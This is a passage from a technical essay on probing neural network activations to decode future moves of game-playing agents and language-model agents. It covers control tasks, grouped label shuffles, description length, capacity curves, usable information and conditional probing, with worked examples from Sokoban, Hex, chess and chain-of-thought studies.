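| 40 | 40 labels | 0.25 | 10 | 0.75 | 30 |
| **80** | | | **50** | | **100** |

Sending all the labels without a probe would take 160 bits. Probes shorten the code for both tasks, but the control task's code is twice as long because its probe needs more examples before its predictions improve. If another 1,000 labels brought the two probes to the same accuracy, the control task's code would still be longer because that task was harder to learn.

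Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Accuracy is in per cent and code length in kilobits:

| ELMo activations | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

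On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the real tags was much shorter. Code length also gave more consistent results across ten probe sizes and depths. The code was shorter for the real tags in all ten cases, while accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight.

A second version of the method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes units that add more bits than they save. On the first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real task, but only to 272 and 260 for the control. This produces a small probe without a manual search, although *Pareto Probing* objects that the result depends on the prior, the assumption about which weights take few bits to send.

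Which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better depends on how description length is used. The code for the real labels is shortest on the first layer, but the code for the control labels is 5.4 times as long as the real one on that layer and 6.2 times as long on the second. The second layer is better by that ratio, and also by selectivity.

Description length also depends on the amount of data. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) plot a probe's loss against the number of training examples and note that description length is the area under this curve up to the size of the dataset. A larger dataset can therefore reverse the ranking of two representations. Suppose a probe on an agent's activations needs 0.5 bits per label throughout, while a probe on the raw board needs 2 bits per label for the first 100 labels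 and 0.1 bits afterwards. The activations have the lower total after 100 labels (50 bits against 200), but the board has the lower total after 1,000 (290 bits against 500).

Whitney and colleagues address this by fixing a tolerance in advance, meaning a loss low enough to count as solving the task, and adding up only the loss above it. With a tolerance of 0.2 bits, this surplus stops growing at 180 bits for the board probe but grows without limit for the activation probe. The researcher has to justify the tolerance, but at least it is stated openly.

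Dataset size matters a great deal when probing agents because researchers can generate as many episodes as they like. Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban probes on about 106,600 steps, each with 64 labelled squares. This gave them about 6.8 million labels for probes with as few as 160 weights. When computing an online code for such data, researchers should keep each episode within a single block, just as they should keep it within either the training set or the test set. Splitting episodes across blocks makes the code too short.

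### How much of the board the probe sees

Language probes usually read the activations of one word, or of two words for a relation between them. Hewitt and Liang mention that this restriction is meant to keep the probe simple. For an agent that plays on a board, researchers similarly have to choose how many squares' activations the probe reads, and this choice can matter more than the form of the probe.

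Suppose the four-by-four grid comes in several variants. In some of them an extra wall blocks one of the two routes, and the agent takes the upper route whenever it is open. A linear probe that reads the raw map of the whole board can then predict whether the agent will leave a4 to the right, without any help from the agent's network:

l_RIGHT = 1 − 2 × (number of extra walls on the upper route)

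If the logit of NEVER is fixed at 0 and the others are lower, the probe predicts RIGHT when the route is open and NEVER when a wall blocks it. This probe is linear and has very few weights that matter, yet it solves the routing problem. A probe that reads the map only at a4 can't do this, because a4 looks the same whether or not there is a wall at a2.

If the second probe reads the network's activations at a4 instead of the map, and predicts the label correctly in both variants, the network must have brought information about the rest of the route to that square. The Sokoban agent does this with convolutions, which combine each square with its neighbours and so pass information across the board one square at a time, and with a pooling step that sends a summary of the whole board to every square. A one-square probe can't trace a route itself because it doesn't move information between squares.

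In larger mazes, a linear probe given the whole board would fail too, because whether a wall matters depends on where the other walls are. A probe with several hidden layers could learn to follow paths and partly solve the puzzle itself. This risk grows with the size of the window and the depth of the probe, and using few weights does not prevent it if the window is wide and there are few routes. Bush and colleagues tested several window sizes and found that a wider window helped probes on the raw observation much more than probes on the activations.

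### Probes that are too weak

A restricted probe can also miss a plan that the agent does represent. Suppose the grid agent stores its choice of route in two activations, each either +1 or −1, and goes up first if they are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe trained by logistic regression ends up with weights of zero and performs at chance. A probe with two hidden units could read the choice perfectly, with one unit responding when both activations are positive and the other when both are negative.

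Hewitt and Liang found that probes with hidden layers predicted dependencies more accurately than the bilinear probe, and concluded that a bilinear function can't extract all of ELMo's information about syntax. The results from their tuned probes give this only modest support. With weight decay, the bilinear probe reached 91.0 per cent accuracy, overtaking the tuned probe with one hidden layer (90.5) but not the one with two (92.8).

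A one-square probe misses anything the network stores elsewhere or spreads over several squares. A probe can also miss information if it is trained to predict the wrong label. Bush and colleagues also trained linear probes on the whole board, with 10,240 weights, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw observation. Yet the one-square probes had decoded much of the agent's coming route from the same activations. To turn a route into "the action in five steps", a probe would have to find the agent, follow the route from there, and often know which of several planned paths comes first. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent does not linearly represent a numbered list of actions, which does not mean that it has no plan.

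A negative result applies only to the probes that produced it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of directions that steer language models towards a task, reports five cases in which even a nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units failed, but acknowledges that a larger decoder might find structure in them.

Always choosing the simplest probe, or always the most accurate one, leads to absurd results. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues compared BERT, a language model whose activations reflect context, with a code that only identifies each word. When the probe was most tightly limited, the word code was best for predicting part of speech, because a weak probe can use little besides word identity. A strong enough probe could get as much information from the original sentence as from any activations, so some researchers defend such probes on other grounds. The same problem arises with agents.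 A very weak probe may learn "wall, therefore NEVER" more easily from the raw map than from the activations, and a very strong one may work out the whole route from either.

### Reading a curve over capacities

It is better to report probe scores over a range of capacities than at a single one. *Pareto Probing* does this by training 50 probes per task and representation, with zero to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units, and plotting the best accuracy achieved at each level of complexity. It measures complexity by how accurately a probe can fit shuffled labels on its own training set, so that probes of different depths and widths can be compared on one axis.

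How much accuracy rises with probe complexity depends on the task. For part-of-speech tagging, simple probes did as well as complex ones, and context-free word vectors did about as well as BERT. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues took this as a sign that the task was too easy. When they switched to parsing whole sentences, accuracy rose with complexity, and BERT clearly outperformed the context-free vectors in English. Future-move labels can be similarly easy to predict if most squares are walls or most moves are forced.

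For an agent, the curve should include the same probes trained on the raw observation. The macro F1 scores below are invented, for two probes that both see the whole grid:

| Hidden units | Activations | Raw map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the two probes perform almost equally well, which is unsurprising if the map and the agent's habits determine its route. The linear probes differ widely, so the network has evidently performed computation that a probe on the map needs hundreds of hidden units to match. Reporting only the last row would hide this difference, while the first row alone would make the moves look much harder to predict from the map than they are.

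A flat curve on the activations is the easiest to interpret, since extra capacity adds nothing. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.961 on one layer of a transformer and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.969. On networks trained towards a different target, the linear probe scored only 0.560, and the probe with a hidden layer did slightly worse. That low score is unlikely to be an artefact of using a linear probe, although the comparison tested only one hidden layer.

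If the curve rises, the control score at each capacity helps to explain why. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probe gained 0.1 points between 10 and 1,000 hidden units while its control accuracy rose by 12.2, so memorisation could easily account for the gain. A large gain on the real task with little change on the control would make memorisation a less likely explanation. The gain could then come from a nonlinear code in the network, or from a rule the probe has learned to compute, such as how to follow a corridor. The raw-observation curve helps to separate these, because a probe that computes the rule from visible features should also improve on raw observations.

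The probe capacities tested need to be close enough together to show where performance begins to rise. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses a linear probe with 4,097 parameters and a hidden-layer probe with 1,049,089 to predict when a language-model agent will next manage its memory. The larger probe has the highest F1 on both targets, but the two sizes are too far apart to show whether ten hidden units would have done as well.

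Researchers who study board-playing agents should separately vary the probe's form and its window, the set of squares it reads. If a linear probe's score rises as the window grows, this suggests that the relevant information is spread over several squares or that the probe is piecing the route together from them. If the score rises with more hidden units while the window stays at one square, the increase can't come from tracing a route across the board, so a nonlinear code at that square is a more plausible explanation. Jenner and colleagues' chess probe, for instance, is bilinear with a rank of 32, and its rank and window could be varied separately.

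## Building a control task when the label is a future move

A control task for future moves keeps the agent's activations and replaces the labels. In part-of-speech tagging, the control label depends only on the word type. A game has no words, so the researcher must choose another feature of the input as the type, and this choice determines what the control score measures.

### What can stand in for the word

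The most literal counterpart is the exact position. Each distinct arrangement of the board gets its own random label, and a probe can succeed only by recognising positions and remembering a label for each one. In most games, however, positions rarely recur from one episode to the next. Suppose the label is one of four equally likely moves and only 2 per cent of the test positions also occur in the training data. By the ceiling formula for control tasks, the best accuracy a probe can expect is

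0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.265

A probe that has memorised every training position therefore scores 26.5 per cent on the control task, only 1.5 points more than a probe that has memorised nothing. With 1,000 test positions, the standard error of such a score is about 1.4 points, so random variation could easily hide the difference. The control no longer measures memorisation, so a probe that scores 85 per cent on the real labels has an expected selectivity of at least 58.5 points whether it has 160 weights or a million.

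When the types are words, the researcher can avoid a low ceiling by scoring the control only on types seen in training. If the types were exact positions, this would leave 20 of 1,000 test examples, most of them probably from the start of the game, before the episodes diverge. Exact positions work better as types in a very small environment. If the grid agent were only ever run on three maps, nearly every position would recur, and a high control score would be a serious warning that the probe could have memorised the real labels in the same way.

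The board square is a more practical type. Each of the grid's sixteen squares gets a random label, such as LEFT for a1 and UP for b1, and keeps it in all episodes. Every square occurs on every board, so the ceiling is 100 per cent. To reach it, the probe has to identify which square it is reading and memorise that square's label. A probe that scores high could also learn the agent's habits at particular squares, such as usually leaving a4 to the right, and predict many real labels from them.

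A low control score is harder to interpret. The Sokoban networks use convolutions, which apply the same weights at every square, so two squares with identical surroundings may have nearly identical activations. A one-square probe would then fail the control because the activations contain little information about location, even if the probe has plenty of capacity. By contrast, a probe that reads the whole board and has its own weights and constants for each square can score 100 per cent from the constants alone, without using the activations.

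A researcher can also define a square's type by the local pattern of walls and pieces around it. If the pattern records only which of the four neighbouring squares are blocked, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible types, and the twelve open squares of the example grid show six of them. If it records the full contents of a three-by-three patch, there are far more. In Sokoban, where each square can hold any of seven things, there are up to 7⁹, or about 40 million, types. Most of these would never recur, which is the same problem that exact positions have.

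To succeed with this type, a probe has to identify the whole local pattern, which a linear probe may be unable to do. If the activations hold one number per neighbour for "blocked" or "open", a probe with a hidden layer can assign arbitrary labels to all sixteen combinations, but a linear probe can't. A high score means the probe could learn arbitrary local rules, such as "corridor running up and down, therefore UP". Probes could well use such shortcuts on the real labels, so the local pattern is perhaps the closest equivalent of the word type.

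The current move is the easiest type for a probe to recognise. A grid has only four moves, and the last layers of the network have to represent the current one because the network is about to output it. Almost any probe can read it there and learn four random labels, so control accuracy will be close to 100 per cent and selectivity may be negative. This makes the control a very weak test of the probe's capacity. The current move also strongly predicts later moves, since an agent in a corridor usually keeps going, and random labels destroy this connection. The current move is more useful in a different kind of control that preserves the connection.

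### Shuffling labels within groups

In a grouped shuffle, the researcher permutes the real future-move labels only among positions that share some feature. The table shows six invented positions from different boards, each labeled with the agent's move three steps later.

| Current move | Real label | Full shuffle | Grouped shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP | UP | RIGHT | UP |
| UP | UP | RIGHT | RIGHT |
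| UP | RIGHT | UP | UP |
| RIGHT | RIGHT | UP | DOWN |
| RIGHT | RIGHT | DOWN | RIGHT |
| RIGHT | DOWN | RIGHT | RIGHT |

A probe that uses only the current move, and predicts that the agent will repeat it, gets four of the six real labels right. It also gets four right after the grouped shuffle, because the three positions where the current move is UP still have two UP labels and one RIGHT label among them. After the full shuffle, it gets two right. The grouped shuffle therefore keeps the relationship between the labels and the current move, but removes the labels' relationship to everything else that distinguishes the positions.

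The choice of control can change selectivity considerably. In an invented example, a probe predicts the later move with 85 per cent accuracy. A control with fully random labels gives 27 per cent, which is close to guessing, and a grouped shuffle by current move gives 60 per cent. Selectivity is therefore 58 points against the random control but only 25 against the grouped one. The 33-point difference, more than half of the 58 points, could come from information about the current move alone, because the grouped shuffle preserves that move's predictive value. So with future moves, high selectivity against a random control is not enough to show that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, which is how *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets high selectivity.

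For a feature with values g and future moves y, the best expected accuracy on the shuffled labels is

Σ_g P(g) · max_y P(y | g)

This is the accuracy of always answering with the most common later move in each group. In the example, it would be 60 per cent if the most common later move followed each current move 60 per cent of the time. A researcher can calculate it by counting, without training a probe. Training the control probe then shows how much of that accuracy a probe can reach from the activations. If counting gives 60 per cent and the control probe reaches only 45 per cent, the probe recovers the current move imperfectly from that layer, and the current move probably explains less of the probe's score on the real task.

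A grouped shuffle measures a feature's predictive value. Like a full shuffle, it doesn't measure memorisation, so a researcher worried about both also needs a type-level control.

If all positions form one group, the grouped shuffle is a full shuffle. If every position is its own group, no label moves, so the control is identical to the real task and selectivity is zero. Small groups also leave many labels in place, because a random permutation keeps an average of one item per group in its original position, whatever the group's size. Half of the positions therefore keep their own label in groups of two, compared with 1 per cent in groups of 100. Grouping by several features at once quickly makes the groups too small.

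The 25 points that remain in the example could come from the walls, which are visible on the board, rather than from a plan. On the first step of the upper route, the squares a2, a3, d2 and d3 all lie in vertical corridors, and their labels are UP, UP, NEVER and NEVER. A full shuffle might assign RIGHT to a2, although a wall at b2 makes that move impossible, and the probe then gets credit just for ruling out moves that walls block. Grouping squares by local pattern before shuffling avoids this, because no square in such a corridor ever has the label RIGHT.

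Comparisons with chance have a similar weakness, which grows with the length of the predicted route. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares its N-step route decoders with a chance level of 0.25^N, which is 0.4 per cent for four steps. Suppose a decoder can read only the next move and repeats it for the whole route. If the agent keeps its heading with a probability of 0.6 at each step, this decoder would get 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, of four-step routes right. That is more than fifty times the chance level, even though the decoder reads no later moves from the network.

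### Both controls on chain-of-thought states

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both a type-level control and a grouped shuffle. They had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions step by step, and recorded the activations at every token of the reasoning. They then patched each of these states into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. The label records whether the patched run gave the correct answer. This is not a move in a game, but as with a future move, a researcher can find out the label only by letting the network continue.

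Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a separate linear probe for each of 25 tasks. States from early in the reasoning have a higher success rate than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating a state's position. To check for this, they used position in the reasoning as the type. Their origin control gives all states at the same position one fixed random label, drawn so that the overall success rate stays the same. Their within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate.

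The scores below are AUROCs averaged over the tasks, at the layer the paper's main text reports for each model. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
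| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at these layers, and at least 0.138 for 49 of them, so position alone does not explain the probes' success. The result is much less convincing for the remaining probe, trained on Qwen for a causal judgement task, which had a within-position selectivity of 0.042 and an origin selectivity of −0.021. That probe scored 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 between test folds, so it may have learned nothing.

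The grouped shuffle gave the lower control score on average, whereas in the invented example with moves it gave the higher one. The difference comes from how the labels depend on the type. In the origin control, the position completely determines the label, so a probe that could identify every position would score close to 1. The scores of about 0.6 suggest that the linear probes can tell positions apart only roughly. In the within-position control, even perfect knowledge of the position would help only as far as success rates differ between positions, and they seem to differ modestly. Neither control is always the stricter one, since on GSM8K's school mathematics questions the within-position control scored higher than the origin control for both models, probably because position predicts success better there.

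Step number is the equivalent of a token's position in an episode and should be treated the same way. In the grid, ten of the sixteen squares have the label NEVER at the first step, and fifteen have it just before the agent reaches the goal. A probe that decodes how late it is in the episode can therefore gain accuracy by predicting NEVER more often at later steps. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied language-model agents doing household tasks in a text environment and measured how strongly an earlier exchange about the agent's plan still affected its activations. On held-out tasks, step number alone explained 57.5 per cent of the variance in this effect, and a probe on the activations explained 84.7 per cent. The probe would have looked much better against a control that removed the influence of time than it does against step number alone.

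### Frequencies, episodes and repeated draws

Each label should be about as common in the control task as in the real one. Hewitt and Liang considered this minor for part-of-speech tagging, but NEVER is so common among the square labels that it can't be ignored here. If 62.5 per cent of the real labels are NEVER and the researcher draws control labels evenly from the five classes, a probe that always answers NEVER gets 62.5 per cent on the real task and 20 per cent on the control. Its selectivity is 42.5 points, although it has learned nothing about the agent. If the label frequencies matched, its selectivity would be about zero. A grouped shuffle matches the frequencies automatically.

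Even with matched frequencies, macro F1 is a better score than accuracy for both tasks, but it works only if there are enough types for every class to appear. If the type is the current move, there are four types and five classes, so at least one class is always missing from the control labels. With 64 board squares and matched frequencies, each direction gets six squares on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, so a draw can easily leave a direction with only two or three. Fixing the number of squares per class in advance, and randomising only which squares get which label, prevents this.

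Neighbouring steps share most of their labels and most of the board, which is another reason to split the data by episode. In the grid, the label of a4 is RIGHT from the first step until the agent leaves that square, and the activations change little from one step to the next. If a researcher randomly assigns 80 per cent of steps to training and 20 per cent to testing, about 96 per cent of the test steps have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A probe with enough capacity can then memorise episodes and score highly on the test steps in between.

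A control task won't necessarily reveal a leak between neighbouring steps in the training and test sets, and may even make the result look better. Random labels for exact positions differ between neighbouring steps, and a grouped shuffle of individual steps also breaks the link between neighbours' labels. In both cases the leak raises the real score but not the control score, so selectivity goes up. Researchers therefore need to split the data by episode whichever control they use. Episodes that start from the same level should all go into the same part of the split, because a deterministic agent will play them identically.

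The language-model studies split their data in the same way. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the states of a question in one fold, because states from one line of reasoning are strongly correlated, and shuffled the labels separately within each fold. Mehta and Datta held out 16 complete tasks at a time from a set of 80. Researchers should also compute error bars over episodes, because steps within an episode are correlated, and a thousand steps from ten episodes therefore contain far less independent information than a thousand steps from a thousand episodes.

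Liétard and colleagues used repeated draws, which matter even more in type-level controls for moves because these often have far fewer types than a vocabulary has words. The spread between draws should be reported with the average, since a selectivity of 5 points means little if the control score changes by 8 from one draw to the next. Mehrafarin and Konstas drew labels separately for each task and layer, so random variation from single draws should largely cancel out in their averages, but it could still affect the result for an individual task.

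The control probe's settings also affect selectivity. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each control probe with the regularization penalty they had selected for the real probe. This keeps the two probes comparable, but a penalty chosen for the control labels might have raised the control score and lowered selectivity.

Type-level controls are useless when a probe is tested in a different environment from the one it was trained in, because the random labels of one game have no relation to those of another. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore left out the origin control when they tested probes on tasks the probes had not been trained on. The within-position control still works, because success rates can follow similar patterns in both tasks. On other tasks, probes trained on this control scored 0.518 and 0.507 for the two models, while the real probes averaged 0.663 and 0.630.

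### Random controls in studies of Hex and chess

Two early probing studies of game-playing networks included controls described as random. Neither measures how much the probe can memorise.

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of pieces. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to study an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex. AlphaZero agents combine a neural network with a search through possible moves, and learn by playing against themselves. The probes were trained to detect known patterns such as the bridge, where two pieces can be linked in two ways, so the opponent can't block both.

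Lovering and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's procedure and report selectivity, but they scrambled the board instead of randomising the labels. They moved the contents of each cell to another cell according to a fixed random mapping, ran the network on the scrambled boards, and trained a second set of probes to predict the original labels. Their selectivity is accuracy on normal boards minus accuracy on scrambled ones.

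This control tests whether what the network has learned about the board's geometry helps the probe. For a linear probe on the raw board, scrambling the cells only changes which weight belongs to which cell, so selectivity should be about zero. Any selectivity in later layers must come from how the network processes real Hex shapes. The control can't show that the probe is weak, and the difference may partly arise because the network handles scrambled boards badly.

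Selectivity was high for patterns that can win the game at once and slightly lower for patterns that matter only in the long run. It was low for ladders, which are forced sequences along an edge, because the probes could detect them easily. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders have fewer possible configurations because they occur only at the edges. If that is right, the probe could learn them as a short list while relying little on the network's representations. However, all of these labels describe the pieces on the board rather than the moves the agent later played.

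In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained linear probes for about 200 human chess concepts. As one control, they labelled each position with a random number drawn from a normal distribution, to check that the probes were picking up specific concepts and not just separating arbitrary points.

This is the most extreme form of the control, with the exact position as the type. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions before they divided the data, so no test position had occurred in training. On the test set, a probe of any size can do no better than predict the average, which explains none of the variance. A score well above zero would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as duplicates left in the data, but a score of zero would not show whether the probe can memorise labels. Scores on the training set would be more informative.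 Each layer has 16,384 activations, so an unregularised linear probe trained on 100,000 positions would fit about 16 per cent of the variance of pure noise. McGrath and colleagues penalised the probes' weights, which would reduce this figure.

They also split the data by position instead of by game. The resulting leak is probably small. For concepts with continuous values, they drew 160,000 positions from a pool of 100,000 games, so a test position rarely had a close neighbour in the training set.

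Most of McGrath and colleagues' concepts describe the current position, but one group comes close to a future-move label by recording whether the next move in the game captured a piece on a particular square, such as d3 or g5. The games were played by humans, so the label shows what a person did, not what AlphaZero would have done. The training data had equal numbers of positions with and without the capture, but in many of those without it, no piece could have captured on that square. A probe that recognises possible captures could therefore score well without predicting anyone's choice. McGrath and colleagues had a separate label for whether a capture on the square was possible, which is all that a grouped shuffle would need. Shuffling the future-move labels only among positions where the capture was possible would keep the predictive value of the rules in the control task, so any remaining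 selectivity would have to come from information about the player's choice.

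## Separating a plan from what the current position predicts

Researchers can also keep the real labels and change the probe's input to measure how well the current position predicts a future move.

### A maze made mostly of corridors

Suppose an agent walks through a maze and never turns back. It sees a picture of the maze with an arrow marking its position and heading. A probe uses the activations of the agent's network to predict the move the agent will make three steps later. In 80 per cent of positions, the walls allow only one move at that step. In the other 20 per cent, the agent will by then have reached a branch with two open paths, and it takes each half the time.

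A probe that has only learned to read walls gets every corridor right and half of the branches:

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

On a control task with random labels, the same kind of probe might score 30 per cent. Its selectivity is then 60 points, although the network may have no plan at all. Now suppose that a second network does hold a plan, and that a probe can read the right move from it at 90 per cent of branches. The scores, in per cent, are:

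| What the probe reads | Corridors | Branches | All positions | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls only | 100 | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Walls and a plan | 100 | 90 | 98 | 68 |

The plan adds 40 points at the branches but only 8 overall, because most positions are corridors, where the agent has nothing to decide. If a paper reported only the 98 per cent and the 68 points, readers could not tell how much of either was due to the walls.

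The 90 per cent is the move's static predictability, which is how well an observer can predict the move from the current position without any look-ahead by the agent. A control with random labels does not show this predictability, but shuffling the labels among positions with the same open moves would raise the control score to 90 per cent.

Scoring the branches separately needs a larger test set. With 1,000 test positions, only 200 are branches, so the standard error of a score near 50 per cent is about 3.5 points. A gain of 40 points would be detectable with that error, but a gain of 5 would not.

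### The information bound

A network without memory computes its activations from the current position and nothing else. Let S be the position, R the activations and Y the future move. The mutual information I(Y; R) is the average number of bits by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about Y. Because R is a deterministic function of S, the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, gives

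I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; S)

The activations hold no more information about the future move than the position does, even if the agent plans in great detail. The agent computes its plan from the position, and an observer with unlimited computing power could do the same.

After training, the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied always takes the action with the highest logit, and Sokoban is deterministic, so an observer with a copy of the network could play the level forward from the first board and predict every later move. The agent's choices at the branches of the maze may be equally predictable in principle, because it may choose by where the goal is, which the picture also shows. Those choices would look random to an observer who saw only the walls.

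A recurrent agent carries activations over from earlier steps, so the bound on the information they can contain is its whole history of observations, not just the current picture. If the maze picture had no arrow showing which way the agent was heading, a probe on the picture could not tell which end of a corridor came next. A probe on the agent's activations would do much better because they can retain where the agent came from, but that advantage would come from memory of the past. A baseline for such an agent should include at least its last few moves.

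Pimentel and colleagues apply the same inequality to language. They assume that the language model BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations. The sentence can then be recovered from the activations, so both hold exactly the same information about parts of speech or any other property. If probing means estimating mutual information, they call searching for syntax in BERT "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance. Even a perfect probe would reveal only something about the language, not the network. By the same reasoning, a perfect probe on an agent's activations would show how predictable the agent is, but not whether its network had already worked out the move.

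Their argument for using the strongest available probe starts from the same definition. A probe q that assigns probabilities to the labels has an average loss, or cross-entropy, H_q(Y | R), which can never be lower than the true remaining uncertainty H(Y | R). This gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R)

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A better probe narrows this gap, so researchers estimating the mutual information should use the best probe available, whatever its size. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the answer.

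Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In English it was 0.16 bits higher, out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits, while in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as fastText's vectors, because each word's identity, and so its fastText vector, can be recovered from BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative differences to the difficulty of learning this recovery from limited training data. So even with their strongest probes, the estimates partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

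### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them. Anyone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them. Decrypting the messages makes the plans far easier to predict, even though it adds no mutual information.

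To capture this, Xu and colleagues restrict the reader to a predictive family V, a set of models that turn an input into probabilities for Y. V could be all linear probes on a layer, for example. The uncertainty that remains for such a reader is the lowest average loss that any model f in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](Y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader with no input. The usable information is the difference:

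I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if the family V contains every possible function. If V is the family of linear regressions, it equals the share of variance explained multiplied by the variance of Y. V must also satisfy optional ignorance, which means that for any prediction a model in V can make, V includes a model that makes that prediction for every input. Most probes meet this condition because they can set weights to zero. The condition guarantees that an extra input never makes the best prediction worse.

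Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, explains that computing a feature from the input can't create new information but can make existing information more usable. A linear probe might therefore recover little about an agent's future route from the raw picture of the board but a lot from the network's activations, because the network has made that information easier to extract. A network could also make information harder to extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear code can have high mutual information with a property but low usable information for a simple probe.

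Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use Xu and colleagues' theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. Both groups accept the data-processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing is not meaningful, while Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT might make syntax easier to extract. They ask future work to define this rigorously and mention Xu and colleagues' theory as possibly the only attempt so far.

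The reply is convincing for agents, since the rest of the agent's network can also do only limited computation. If extracting a route from a middle layer's encoding of the board would take enormous computation, the few layers after it can't use that route to choose a move. However, those layers are usually more powerful than a linear probe, so a linear family only roughly approximates what they can use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and deliberately don't say which family is correct.

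### What the activations add

Researchers often subtract the score of a probe on a baseline B from the score of a separate probe on the activations R. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing and point out that it can mislead when B and R contain different parts of the answer. They propose conditional probing, in which both probes receive B. One probe reads B together with the activations, the other reads B with zeros in place of the activations, and the difference between their losses is the conditional gain:

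conditional gain = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the maze, let B record which moves the walls will leave open at the later step. If the most common of the four moves makes up 30 per cent of labels and the others are equally common, the uncertainty about the move is 1.99 bits before the probe reads anything. Given B, a probe is certain in the corridors and has one bit of uncertainty at each branch, which averages 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits. If the activations also indicate a way that is right 90 per cent of the time, the uncertainty at a branch falls to 0.47 bits, and the average to 0.094. The conditional gain is then

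0.2 − 0.094 = 0.106 bits

This is a small share of the original 1.99 bits, but 53 per cent of the uncertainty that remains once the walls are known. If a network's activations reflect only the walls, the conditional gain is zero.

The two methods differ most when a layer no longer encodes the walls. Suppose a late layer encodes the chosen way at branches but nothing about corridors. In corridors, a probe on the activations can only guess and is right 30 per cent of the time. Its overall score is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 42 per cent. Baselined probing compares this with the 90 per cent from walls alone, a deficit of 48 points, and so misses the plan. Conditional probing gives the probe both inputs and detects the plan, because the score rises from 90 to 98 per cent.

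Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in language models, using linear probes and the context-free word vectors as B. The table shows the usable information about parts of speech, in bits. The RoBERTa figures are differences between the losses that Hewitt and colleagues report.

| Layer | Baselined | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ELMo, second layer | 0.16 | 0.20 |
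| RoBERTa, layer 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| RoBERTa, layer 7 | 0.210 | 0.226 |

Conditioning on the word vectors halves the first ELMo layer's lead, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the lead came partly from easier access to word identity. In RoBERTa, the decline between the two layers disappears, so the deeper layer seems to lose only what the word vectors already contained. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning does not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

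In theory, the conditional gain is never negative, but estimates from finite data can be. On the sentiment task, the probe with both the word vectors and RoBERTa's fourth layer had a loss of 0.549 bits, higher than the 0.545 from the fourth layer alone. An agent's activations can add thousands of inputs to a handful of baseline features, which makes overfitting more likely. If the gain is close to zero, it is useful to check whether shuffling the activations among the examples produces a similar gain.

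Conditional probing also avoids the grouped shuffle's problem of groups becoming too small, because B can include walls, heading, step number and distance to the goal together.

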